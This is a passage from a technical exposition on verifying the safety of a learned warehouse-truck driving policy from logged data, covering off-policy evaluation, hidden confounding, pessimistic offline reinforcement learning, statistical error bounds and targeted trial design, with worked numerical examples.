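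| Estimator | Conditions that suit it | Near the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-step importance sampling, divided by the sum of the weights | short runs, similar policies | 4.7% |
| Liu and colleagues' visitation ratios | long runs, similar policies | 19.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | random outcomes, very different policies | 23.7% |
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | badly misspecified models | 30.0% |

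Fitted Q evaluation learns the long-term value of each state-action pair from the logged transitions, without importance weights or a world model. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas and Brunskill, introduces MAGIC, which combines such predictions with doubly robust corrections and adjusts how much of the run each covers.

Long runs made every estimator less accurate, especially those that use importance weights. When the two policies differed greatly and data were scarce, direct predictions did better than the weighted estimators, which caught up as the data grew. When the researchers removed relevant information from the state, the combined estimators did substantially better than direct predictions. The two warehouse policies differ greatly and the data include few fast corners, so fitted Q evaluation would be a sensible first choice, with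 a combined estimator as a check in case the state lacks relevant information.

*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) used occasionally extreme rewards to compare the usual least-squares fit of the average with a method that estimates the whole distribution of returns and takes the average from that. In 400 trials of a toy problem, the new method's estimates all lay between −0.2 and 0.2, while many of the least-squares estimates fell outside this range and were wrong. The difference could matter if the company wants to estimate repair costs, because one collapsed rack can cost more than a thousand scratches. It matters less for estimating the probability of harm, because each run then counts only as 0 or 1.

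A safety case needs evidence that a 95% upper limit on harm holds 95% of the time, but most benchmarks, including the two below, don't test this. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) evaluates ten target policies of varying ability for each task. It scores an estimator by its average error, whether it ranks the policies correctly, and how much reward is lost by choosing the policy it rates best. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses similar scores to compare a world model with fitted Q evaluation, importance sampling and doubly robust estimation.

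The engineers can test the estimators themselves with a protocol like the one in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025). They treat one simulator as the real warehouse, generate logs in it with a cautious policy, and apply each estimator to a fast policy whose true risk they can compute. By repeating this many times, they learn how often each upper limit falls below the true risk. The test's relevance depends on how well the simulator matches the warehouse, so they should repeat it with several simulators that differ in floor friction and load behaviour.

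### When the logs omit the reason for an action

A model can learn the wrong effect of an action from logs even if they record everything relevant. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, simulated a ball that a controller pushes back towards a target line. A push of size a raises the ball's height y by a, plus some noise. The controller pushes harder the further the ball is below the line, with a ≈ (62.5 − y)/15. In the logs, harder pushes tend to be followed by lower positions because the ball was lower to begin with. A model fitted in the usual way had a small error on the logged data but learned that a harder push makes the ball go lower.

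A coverage check could have caught this problem, because the logs contain hardly any cases with the same height and a different push. Hidden confounding, where an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome, is harder to detect because it can make predictions wrong even where data are plentiful.

For example, the warehouse logs omit what the drivers see in the aisle. Suppose someone is in the aisle 20% of the time. The drivers go fast 50% of the time when it is empty and 1% of the time when it is occupied. A fast truck in an occupied aisle hits someone 10% of the time, and there are no other collisions.

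About 40% of the logged passes are fast, so the logs cover fast passes very well. Only one in 200 of those fast passes was in an occupied aisle, so their collision rate is 0.05%. A new policy that always goes fast, with no information about whether the aisle is occupied, will meet someone on 20% of its passes and have a collision rate of 2%, which is 40 times the rate for the logged fast passes.

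Importance weights don't correct this. The drivers went fast on 40.2% of passes and the new policy always does, so every fast pass gets the same weight of about 2.5. The weighted collision rate is still 0.05%, and the effective sample size is high. A world model fitted to the logs also predicts 0.05%, so the doubly robust estimate is also 0.05%. More logs would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

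This kind of confounding is likely whenever people produced the data, because they often know more than the records contain. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that it can also arise when the machine that collected the data had better sensors than the one that will use the new policy.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of doctors deciding when to start antibiotics for sepsis. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, and can also raise the patient's risk of death. If the hospital's records omit the condition, early antibiotics may look more effective than they are.

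Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, explain that logs with hidden confounding don't determine a new policy's exact value. The engineers can still bound it if they assume a limit on how strongly the missing information influenced the drivers. In the warehouse, 0.02% of all passes were fast and ended in a collision. If the drivers would have gone fast at least 1% of the time whatever they saw, a policy that always goes fast has a collision rate of at most 0.02%/0.01, or 2%, which is the true rate. If the engineers assumed at least 10% instead, the bound would be 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate, and they couldn't detect the mistake from the logs.

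The bound also gets worse when hidden information affects many decisions, because each decision can contribute another factor like this. Namkoong and colleagues show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even if the influence on each one is small. Their bounds are much more useful when hidden information affects only one decision, such as the first dose of antibiotics when staff follow a standard protocol afterward. The warehouse engineers can't assume this, because a truck driver looks down the aisle all the time. They would do better to find out what the drivers could see and add it to the state, for example by matching the logs with security camera recordings.

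## Assuming the worst where the data are silent

Camera footage can fill some gaps in the old logs, but it can't show what happens at high speed on a wet ramp where nobody ever drove fast. The engineers can still reach a verdict if they assume a bad outcome wherever the data don't determine what would happen. Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism.

### Changing the policy and changing the verdict

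The engineers can apply pessimism when they train the policy, by teaching it to avoid states where the model may be wrong. They can also leave the policy unchanged and apply pessimism when they judge it, by counting every simulated run that enters such a state as harmful.

A run that enters an unknown state may end well or badly in reality, so only counting it as harmful guarantees that it doesn't make the estimated risk too low. A policy trained to avoid unknown states avoids them in the model, but the real truck may still slide into one after a corner that the model predicts wrongly.

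Doing both makes sense, because a policy that keeps to familiar states has fewer runs counted as harmful and so gets a better verdict. But the number in the safety case has to come from the verdict.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

*MOPO* trains a policy in the learned model with the reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ u(s,a),

where u(s,a) is a score for the model's uncertainty at that pair and λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy can still go somewhere unfamiliar if the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

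The guarantee assumes that u is at least as large as the model's one-step error at every state-action pair. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ should then be γ/(1−γ), because an error at one step can affect the reward of every later step. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 costs about as much as the largest possible reward for a step. Under these conditions, a policy's total penalised reward in the model is never higher than its total reward in the real world. The proof uses the telescoping sum again, with u in place of the unknown error. For harm within T steps, the same argument gives

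p_P ≤ p_M + Σ E[u(sₜ,aₜ)], with t running from 0 to T−1,

where the averages are over the model's own rollouts. This holds for any fixed policy, however the engineers trained it, so they can use it as a verdict too.

A further theorem shows that the trained policy's real return is at least the real return of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the total uncertainty π accumulates in the model. If π is the human drivers' policy, the trained policy can't do much worse than they did, provided the uncertainty is low on their data. But the theorem only bounds return, so it covers accidents only as far as the reward includes them.

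All of this depends on having a score u that bounds the error, which the analysis assumes is available. In the experiments, *MOPO* trains several networks to predict a distribution over the next state and uses the largest standard deviation among their predictions as the score. *MOPO* acknowledges that this score has no theoretical guarantee, and it leaves λ for the user to tune. On the wet ramp, where the networks can agree without any data, the penalty would be small even though the error could be 1.

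The experiments used D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets from simulated robots, where a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Training with the penalty gave a higher average score than the same kind of training without it on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was a dataset that mixed expert and mediocre runs by the Hopper robot, where the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. Simply imitating the runs in that dataset scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that the method often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

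A penalised policy can also make good use of unfamiliar states. In one test, a simulated cheetah had to jump, but the data came from a cheetah that had learned only to run. The policy trained with the penalty earned 4,017 points, compared with 2,971 for training without it and 1,809 for the best logged run. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a similar penalty to train policies for physical robots.

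### Ending the run at an unknown pair

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead divides state-action pairs strictly into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's one-step error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Every other pair is unknown, even if the model happens to be right about it. *MOReL* then changes the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives the lowest possible reward at every step.

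In a safety proof, HALT counts as harm. Suppose a real run and a simulated run proceed side by side, as in Ahmed and Khalil's argument. The real run can end in harm only if the simulated run reaches harm or HALT, or if the two runs separate at a known pair. Therefore

p_P ≤ P(simulated run reaches harm or HALT) + Tα.

Kidambi and colleagues prove a version for discounted rewards, with an extra term for errors in the distribution of starting states. Their theorem covers every policy, and they recommend the altered model for evaluating policies as well as training them.

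The choice of α can make the bound useless. Suppose the engineers can guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for slow driving (region A) and at most 0.17 for fast, loaded corners (region B), but have no limit for the wet ramp (region C). If they set α at 0.17, only the ramp is unknown, but Tα over five manoeuvres is 0.85. If they set α at 0.01, Tα falls to 0.05, but fast corners also become unknown, and 85% of runs end in HALT if the manoeuvres are independent. Using a separate error limit for each region avoids this trade-off.

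In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and call a pair unknown if any two of them disagree by more than a tuned threshold. This doesn't guarantee any particular α, and the wet ramp could pass as known. Still, the method averaged 64.4 on the 12 D4RL datasets, against 36.6 for *MOPO*, and scored 108.7 on the Hopper data where the penalty had done badly. In tests on four simulated robots, a policy's value in the altered model never rose much above its real value during training. This is encouraging for using such a model to evaluate policies, although the result concerns average return on tasks with plenty of data.

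*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both methods assume a known reward function. Similarly, a verifier must either know which states count as harmful or add the term for mistakes in scoring to its bound.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that learns only from old data. If the best policy spends a small share of its time at state-action pairs missing from the data, then in some cases any learned policy falls short of it by an amount roughly proportional to that share. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises practitioners not to deploy a policy when coverage is poor, until they can collect more data.

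### Keeping the new policy close to the old one

Delgrange and colleagues limit how much the policy may change, so they don't need an uncertainty score. For each action in each state, the new policy's probability divided by the old policy's must stay between 2−C and C, where C lies between 1 and 2. The new policy also can't take an action that the old one never took in that state.

Their theorem limits the gap between the new policy's return in the model and in the world to

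L × (model's loss on the old policy's data) / (1/D − γ),

where L is the average length of a run under the old policy and D is the largest ratio between the two policies. The loss combines the model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions. The engineers can estimate it from ordinary held-out logs, which become informative again because the new policy hardly leaves them. The theorem also requires the model to be smooth, so that similar states lead to similar outcomes, and D has to be less than 1/γ.

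D is limited because the mismatch between the two policies' visits can grow by a factor of D at each step, while discounting multiplies each step's weight by γ. The total stays finite only if γD is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, D must stay below about 1.0101. The fraction 1/(1/D − γ) is 100 when the policies are identical, 199 when D is 1.005 and 926 when D is 1.009.

At that setting, a single update can raise an action's probability by only about 1% of its current value. If the drivers took a corner fast 0.1% of the time and the engineers want a policy that does so 30% of the time, they need at least 568 updates, with fresh data from the real warehouse after each one. Delgrange and colleagues designed the method for such repeated interaction, so it doesn't help a company that wants to verify one large change before the truck moves.

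The guarantee is also relative to the old policy. The real return improves by at least the predicted improvement minus an error term, but the new policy may still be dangerous if the old one was. The practical algorithm removes the incentive for large changes without strictly forbidding them. On 57 Atari games, it did better overall than PPO, a standard training algorithm. A variant that trained its policy on runs generated by the world model learned in several games, but its median score was below those of the comparison methods.

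### The worst model in a set

To use a penalty or a boundary in a proof, the engineers need an error limit that really holds. Where they have records, statistics can supply one. Suppose a region has n independent records and k possible outcomes. By the Weissman inequality, the total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

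√( ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) / 2n ).

With four outcomes and 95% confidence for each region, the warehouse logs give these limits:

| Region | Records | Largest possible error | Share of the policy's steps | Contribution over five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: slow driving | 99,900 | 0.005 | 68% | 0.02 |
| B: fast, loaded cornering | 100 | 0.17 | 30% | 0.25 |
| C: fast driving on the wet ramp | 0 | 1 | 2% | 0.10 |

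The model's five-step probability of harm is therefore off by at most about 0.37. The joint confidence that the limits for A and B are both correct is at least 90%. To raise it to 95%, the engineers can compute each limit at 97.5% confidence, which increases the bound to 0.39.

These limits apply to a model that uses the observed frequencies as its predictions, and the calculation assumes that the policy visits the regions in the same proportions in that model. In region B, the predictions of the company's neural network differ from the frequencies by 0.4, so its error could be as large as 0.57, and its five-step bound reaches 1. Replacing the network with a table of frequencies in these regions would be a big improvement.

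The verifier can also compute the highest probability of harm that any model in the set allowed by the limits gives, working backwards from the last step. At each pair, it moves as much probability as the limit permits from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous one. Suppose that at one step the later risk of harm is 2% if the truck holds its line on a fast corner, 4% if it drifts wide, 10% if it skids and 100% if it tips over. With the logged frequencies of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the risk is 8.7%. Moving 17 points from holding the line to tipping raises it to about 25%. On the ramp, the verifier gives the most dangerous outcome a probability of 1. If the real warehouse is in the set, its risk can't exceed this maximum.

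*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding way to train a policy, which is to choose the one with the highest worst-case return across the models in the set. To judge a fixed policy, the engineers only need to find the model in the set that gives it the lowest return.

The highest possible risk depends heavily on the shape of the set. If only tipping counts as harm, and the truck's route determines the next manoeuvre regardless of what happened in the last one, the Weissman limits allow a tipping risk of up to 44% over five manoeuvres. The earlier 95% interval for tipping alone limits the risk per fast corner to 11.3%, which lowers the highest risk over the five manoeuvres to about 27%, including 10 percentage points from the ramp.

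The engineers could now change the policy as well. If a speed cap kept it off the wet ramp and reduced fast corners to 3% of its manoeuvres, the bound on the model's error would fall from 0.37 to about 0.05.

A set like this accounts for error from small samples, but not for every kind of error. In the example with people in the aisles, the Weissman inequality would put the collision rate below about 0.7% after 40,000 logged fast passes, but the new policy's rate was 2%. Assuming the worst within the interval doesn't help if hidden information has left the true rate outside it.

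### Weighing whole theories

A set doesn't distinguish barely possible models from very likely ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose taking plausibility into account to supply the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework. Each complete world model, which they call a theory, starts with a prior probability that Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. They then take the highest prediction of harm among the theories that remain plausible, because an average could be much too low if the correct theory is in the minority.

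Theories are ranked by current probability, and a theory stays in the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory never leaves the set, so the set's highest harm prediction is at least the true harm probability for every action at every time.

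The proof bounds how far the true theory's probability can fall. Let p*(z) be the probability of the next observation z under the true theory, and p̄(z) its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their current plausibility. Seeing z multiplies the true theory's probability by p*(z)/p̄(z), so it multiplies the inverse of that probability by p̄(z)/p*(z). When the true theory generates z, the average of p̄(z)/p*(z) is at most 1. The inverse therefore doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps more than δ times its prior probability, which is enough to stay in the set.

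This argument doesn't require the data to come from one unchanging policy, so it still holds when a fast machine takes over from cautious drivers. Bengio and colleagues also prove that a simpler rule works for independent records from a fixed source once there are enough of them, but they don't establish how many are needed.

Suppose the engineers have three theories about the wet ramp, with tipping risks of 1%, 10% and 60% and prior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The theories agree about everything else and the logs contain no driving on the ramp, so these probabilities never change. The average risk is 2.4%. With α = 0.05, the third theory is excluded and the highest remaining prediction is 10%. But to have 95% confidence if the third theory is true, the engineers need α below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The third theory is then included, and the highest prediction is 60%.

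The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list and has a positive prior probability. The list can be infinite but must be countable. The engineers also need a lower limit on the true theory's prior probability to choose α, and must compute the updated probabilities correctly. If the real risk on the ramp is 80% and no theory on the list allows for that, the theorem doesn't apply.

Bengio and colleagues tried the rule on a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and the game explodes if a reward is too high. With a very small α, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the theories. They list the excess caution as an open problem, and they don't yet know how to compute the probabilities for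 realistic theories or how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.

### When the model is perfect and the method still fails

If penalties work by protecting a policy from the model's errors, a perfect model should give the best results. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. The uncertainty is then zero, so every penalty disappears. The paper compares MOBILE, a leading penalty method, with its own, RAVL. The table gives D4RL scores for five of the nine datasets.

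| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets. Any other method that penalises the model's uncertainty would give the same results, because without the penalties the methods are identical.

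The cause is the length of the simulated runs. To stop model errors from building up, these methods simulate only a few steps from each logged state and use a learned value Q for everything after that. Training updates the value with

Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q(s′,π(s′)).

Some states are reachable only on the last step of a short run. Training uses their values to update the values of earlier states but never corrects them. If such a value starts out too high, the error spreads to the states before it, and the policy learns to head for a state that may be worthless. Sims and colleagues call this the edge-of-reach problem. In a small test environment, supplying the correct values for 0.4% of the states solved it.

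RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, so it is pessimistic about values instead of the model. With learned models, it averages 77.3 across 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because a model's uncertainty tends to be high in the same distant states whose values go uncorrected. They add that models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere.

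This result weakens the evidence from benchmarks, since a penalty can raise a policy's score without bounding the model's error anywhere. It doesn't refute the inequality behind a pessimistic verdict, because that inequality uses no learned values. The engineers could still have the same problem if they simulated only short runs and added a learned estimate of the later risk, so they should simulate each run to its end.

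### Doing well without penalties

Ni and colleagues argue that caution often gives up more reward than it protects. In their simplest example, an agent can choose between two options 100 times. The data show that the first gives a reward half the time and contain nothing about the second. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always chooses the first. An agent trained to do well on average over the plausible cases tries the second option briefly, then keeps whichever is better. Its loss if the second option is worse is small compared with its gain if that option is better.

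They extend this idea to simulated robots with an algorithm called NEUBAY. It trains a policy with a memory on an ensemble of models, so that the policy can adapt to whichever model resembles the real environment. It doesn't penalize uncertainty, but it ends a simulated run when the models disagree too much. On 33 datasets it roughly matched the leading pessimistic methods, and it got the best published result on seven of them. Its simulated runs routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short runs overestimated values and failed, much as the edge-of-reach explanation would predict.

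*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports better benchmark results than pessimistic methods. Its algorithm draws models at random from a weighted ensemble without penalising uncertainty, but it keeps the policy close to a reference policy, so some caution remains. The weights depend on how well each model fits the algorithm's current value estimates, so a high weight isn't direct evidence that a model predicts the real world well. The paper's guarantees concern convergence and average return under those weights.

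Other researchers still use pessimism. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, end simulated runs where the model's predictions look implausible and penalise disagreement between value estimates. They report higher returns, especially where data are sparse or the dynamics change abruptly. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, begin their treatment of fixed datasets with an algorithm that scores each option by its lower confidence bound. The evidence suggests that explicit penalties aren't necessary for a high return, and that they do the most harm when the logged behaviour was poor.

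### Why a high return is not a verdict

A policy can have a high average return and still be too dangerous. Suppose one truck policy moves 100 pallets per shift but tips the truck once in 100 shifts, losing half that shift's pallets, so it averages 99.5. Another moves 90 and tips the truck once in 10,000 shifts. Training for average return favours the faster policy, but a specification that allows at most one tip in 1,000 shifts rules it out. Benchmarks like D4RL would record only the averages.

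Averaging over theories causes a similar problem. In the ramp example, 2.4% fairly summarizes what the engineers believe about the next drive. But the real rate in this warehouse is 1%, 10% or 60%, and every drive over a year will face that same rate. The agent in Ni and colleagues' example can try the unknown option because a bad result uses up one turn out of 100. A truck that tries the ramp with people nearby may kill someone before the policy has learned anything.

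Pessimistic verdicts also rule out many policies that are in fact safe. This costs the company money, and it can lead to more deaths if the human drivers have more accidents than the new policy would. A failed verdict means only that the data don't establish safety. For fast corners, establishing it would take much more data. Lowering the error limit there from 0.17 to 0.01 would require about 28,000 independent records, and the engineers have 100.

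## Collecting new data where the policy will go

The company can't wait for its drivers to take 28,000 fast corners, but it can run its own trials. Suppose it closes off part of the warehouse and can pay for 2,500 trial manoeuvres before deployment. The engineers should choose the manoeuvres that lower the safety bound most, even if they would learn more about trucks in general from others.

### Ranking the trials

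The bound adds up the model's errors over a run, so a region matters more if the policy visits it often and if the error there could be large. It also matters what an error can lead to. The derivation of the bound multiplied each error by g(s′), the real risk of harm after arriving in s′, and allowed g to be anything from 0 to 1. But the probabilities in M and P both add up to 1, so only differences in g count. One step's error therefore changes the probability of harm by at most e(s,a) times the gap between the highest and lowest risk among the possible next states. This gap, r, measures the region's relevance to the specification. Over T steps, a region adds at most

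T × (share of visits) × (limit on the error) × r

to the bound.

Suppose the policy spends a tenth of its steps docking at chargers, where the model's error could be as large as 0.3. If a crooked dock changes the later risk of harm by at most one percentage point (r = 0.01), docking adds only 0.0015 over five steps and isn't worth a trial. If the engineers can't put a limit on r, they must set it to 1. Slow driving (region A) then adds 0.02, fast, loaded corners (region B) add 0.25, and the wet ramp (region C) adds 0.10, as before.

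The states that contribute most to the error bound aren't always the best place for the next trial. The statistical limit on the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, so early records reduce it far more than later ones. Fifty more fast corners would lower the five-step bound by about 0.05, while the first 50 runs on the ramp would lower it by about 0.08. After those 50 runs, more corners would lower the bound further than more ramp runs would.

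Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, calculate this effect directly. In their example, a vehicle delivers a package across five types of terrain and may slip on each. Its expected travel time is most sensitive to the chance of slipping on the fourth type. But there are already 60 samples from that terrain, and one more would lower the upper bound on travel time by only 0.07 steps. One more sample from the first type, which has only 12, would lower it by 2.74 steps. A sample from the third type would not lower it at all, because the route never crosses that terrain.

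Exploring everything equally is much less efficient. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that uniform exploration gives a performance bound that grows with the number of states and actions. If the warehouse trucks can perform 1,000 kinds of manoeuvre, 2,500 trials give only two or three of each, and the bound hardly improves. But uniform exploration doesn't require knowing the policy in advance, so it suits a company that wants one model for many future policies and can collect enough data.

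The engineers can collect data for the target policy without running it. In normal running, the policy would need about 6,700 manoeuvres to produce 2,000 fast corners, while a test driver can drive one fast corner after another. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows that running a well-chosen different policy can give more accurate estimates of a policy's value than running the policy itself. But within each region, the trials should resemble what the policy will do. If the test driver picks only the tightest corners, the measured tipping rate will be higher than the rate for the policy's usual mix of corners.

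Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) encountered the same bias in *DEPLOY-RL* when searching for operating conditions, such as sensor noise or delay, in which an industrial controller begins to fail. Their rule favours conditions that are common in operation, where the predicted performance is close to the pass mark and the prediction is uncertain. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, this rule needed 152 runs, while other methods needed 280 to 320. The chosen runs over-represent rare conditions, so they calibrate the final decision on separate runs drawn from the expected operating conditions.

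### What 2,500 trials buy

Suppose the engineers spend 2,000 trials on fast corners and 500 on the wet ramp, and then refit the model so that its predictions in each region equal the observed frequencies. With four outcomes and 95% confidence for each region, the limits become:

| Region | Records after the trials | Error limit before | Error limit after | Five-step contribution before | Five-step contribution after |
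| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: slow driving | 99,900 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B: fast, loaded cornering | 2,100 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C: fast driving on the wet ramp | 500 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The bound on the model's error falls from about 0.37 to about 0.08, or to 0.09 if the engineers want 95% confidence in all three limits together. The exact split hardly matters, since moving 130 trials from the ramp to the corners would lower the bound by less than 0.001. The engineers should fix the numbers of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good would invalidate the confidence levels.

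Reducing the model's error doesn't make the policy safer. Trucks actually tip on 5% of fast corners, so the refitted model will predict roughly a 7% chance of tipping over five manoeuvres, and the policy will fail any sensible specification. The engineers could have predicted this from the old logs, which already put the tipping rate above 1.6% per fast corner, or at least a 2.4% chance over five manoeuvres. If the specification allows 1%, they can reject the policy without further corner trials. Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, build this check into the choice of experiments. They first compute which values of the unknown probabilities would satisfy the specification, then choose the experiments that best reveal whether the true values are among them.

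The trials are still useful for finding a better policy, but the figure of 0.08 applies only while the policy stays fixed. Suppose the engineers search again in the refitted model, and the new policy avoids tight corners by using the ramp for 30% of its manoeuvres instead of 2%, with slow driving falling to 40%. The limits for each region still hold, because they depend on the trucks and the floor, not on the policy. But the ramp now has 15 times as much weight in the bound, which rises to about 0.18. If the new policy instead replaces some slow driving with fast reversing, which nobody has tried, on 10% of its steps, the bound rises to about 0.58. The search might also produce a policy that more often takes the corners in region B that differ most from the tested ones, and the calculation would not account for this.

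### Ross and Bagnell's loop

Each new policy calls for new data, so Ross and Bagnell collect data during the policy search. They start with a rough model and find a policy that performs well in it. In each round, they take half of the new transitions from real runs of the current policy and half from an exploration source, such as an expert's runs. They add these to all the earlier data, refit the model, and search for a new policy in it.

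Let J(π) be the real expected cost of policy π, with later costs discounted by γ. The guarantee says that the best policy π̂ from all the rounds satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_search + c H (ε_model + ε_regret)

for any comparison policy π′. Here ε_search is the average amount by which the search falls short of π′ in the models, and ε_model is the error of the best available model on all the data collected. The term ε_regret shrinks as the rounds continue, provided the refitting method meets a standard condition from online learning. H equals γ/(1−γ)² times the range of the cost per step. The factor c is the largest ratio between how often π′ visits a state-action pair and how often the exploration source does. If the exploration source covers what a good policy would do, c is small.

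For a model fitted once to a fixed batch of data, the corresponding bound replaces c with the average of two ratios, one for π′ and one for the learned policy itself. Nobody knows the second ratio before the search, and the search tends to make it large by exploiting the model where data are scarce. In the warehouse, the ratio is 300 at fast corners and infinite on the ramp. Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which the real loss is as large as this bound allows, so more data from the old policy can't give the better guarantee, and the new policy could be arbitrarily worse than the old one.

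In the loop, half of each round's data comes from the current policy, so no state-action pair can be more than twice as common in the policy's runs as in that round's data. If the policy exploits a model's mistake about the ramp, the next batch of data contains the ramp. Without the other half, which comes from exploration, the models might fit a mediocre policy's runs very well and contain no sign that a better policy exists.

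Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables. For hovering, they tried three exploration sources, with and without a control delay. The loop produced policies that hovered well with all three sources, while fitting to a fixed batch worked with only one source in each delay setting. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off.

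The guarantee is not enough for a safety case because it only compares the learned policy with another policy, and doesn't show that the risk is below an absolute limit. It also requires a model that fits all the data well. If none of the available models can represent a load shifting on its pallet, the training error stays high, and the engineers can at least see that they need a better kind of model. The warehouse engineers should therefore use the loop to find a policy, freeze it, and keep part of the trial budget for the regions it visits. They also have to prevent accidents in the early rounds, when real trucks run policies optimised in a bad model.

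### Which data improve a learned simulator

Hansen and Wang compare sources of new data for a video world model. They collected 427 hours of data from 210 simulated control tasks, such as walking, moving objects and playing arcade games. They used 200 tasks for training and held out the other 10. They use three predictors of hallucination, meaning generated video that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics. The first turns the predicted frame into an image, encodes it again and measures the change. The second measures how much a prediction still changes in the later stages of generation, and the third compares predictions that start from different random noise. They divide all three scores by the amount of motion in the scene, because motion inflates them. On 9,000 held-out sequences, the scores' correlation with rollout error was about 0.80 in magnitude.

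Hansen and Wang then gave the model 50 new runs of each unseen task, varying only who or what chose the actions. For the curiosity-driven runs, the first predictor scored possible action sequences, and the robot carried out the sequence with the most predicted hallucination. They trained the model further on each set of runs, used it to plan, and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new runs | Task score |
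| --- | --- |
| No new runs | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All five sources together | 0.390 |

Acting at random without any model scored 0.118. Data collected through curiosity achieved about 90% of the score from expert or human data without needing an expert, although with only three test episodes per task, the difference could be due to chance. More surprisingly, adding data collected with random actions made the predicted video far more accurate but made planning in the model worse than adding no new runs. Judging the new data by video quality alone would therefore have been misleading.

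The predictions were most accurate on behaviour like the new data. The model trained on human play beat the one trained on expert runs by a wide margin on recordings of human play, but did worse on recordings of experts. The experiment supports collecting data where the target policy will go, but only in simulation. The task score also doesn't measure the error used in a safety bound.

*PlayWorld* tests a similar idea on a physical robot arm. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had one AI model propose tasks from camera images, such as pushing or stacking an object, and another carry them out. Small changes in how the instructions were worded made the robot behave differently, and its failures provided examples of slips, collisions and missed grasps. The researchers trained a video world model on 30 hours of this play and compared it with models trained on six hours of human-operated data. Across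 18 policies, the success rates predicted by the robot-play model had a correlation of 0.877 with the real ones. The models trained on human data often showed a grasp succeeding when the real one failed.

The extra hours explain only part of the difference. Even with six hours of each kind of data, robot play gave better predictions of failures, and adding more human demonstrations helped little. Human play, in which an operator handled the objects freely, gave the worst estimates of policy success, although it had done well in Hansen and Wang's experiment. Yin and colleagues suggest that variety can hurt when it doesn't match what the policies do. For the warehouse, that is a reason to base trials on the target policy's own manoeuvres rather than ask the drivers to "try unusual things".

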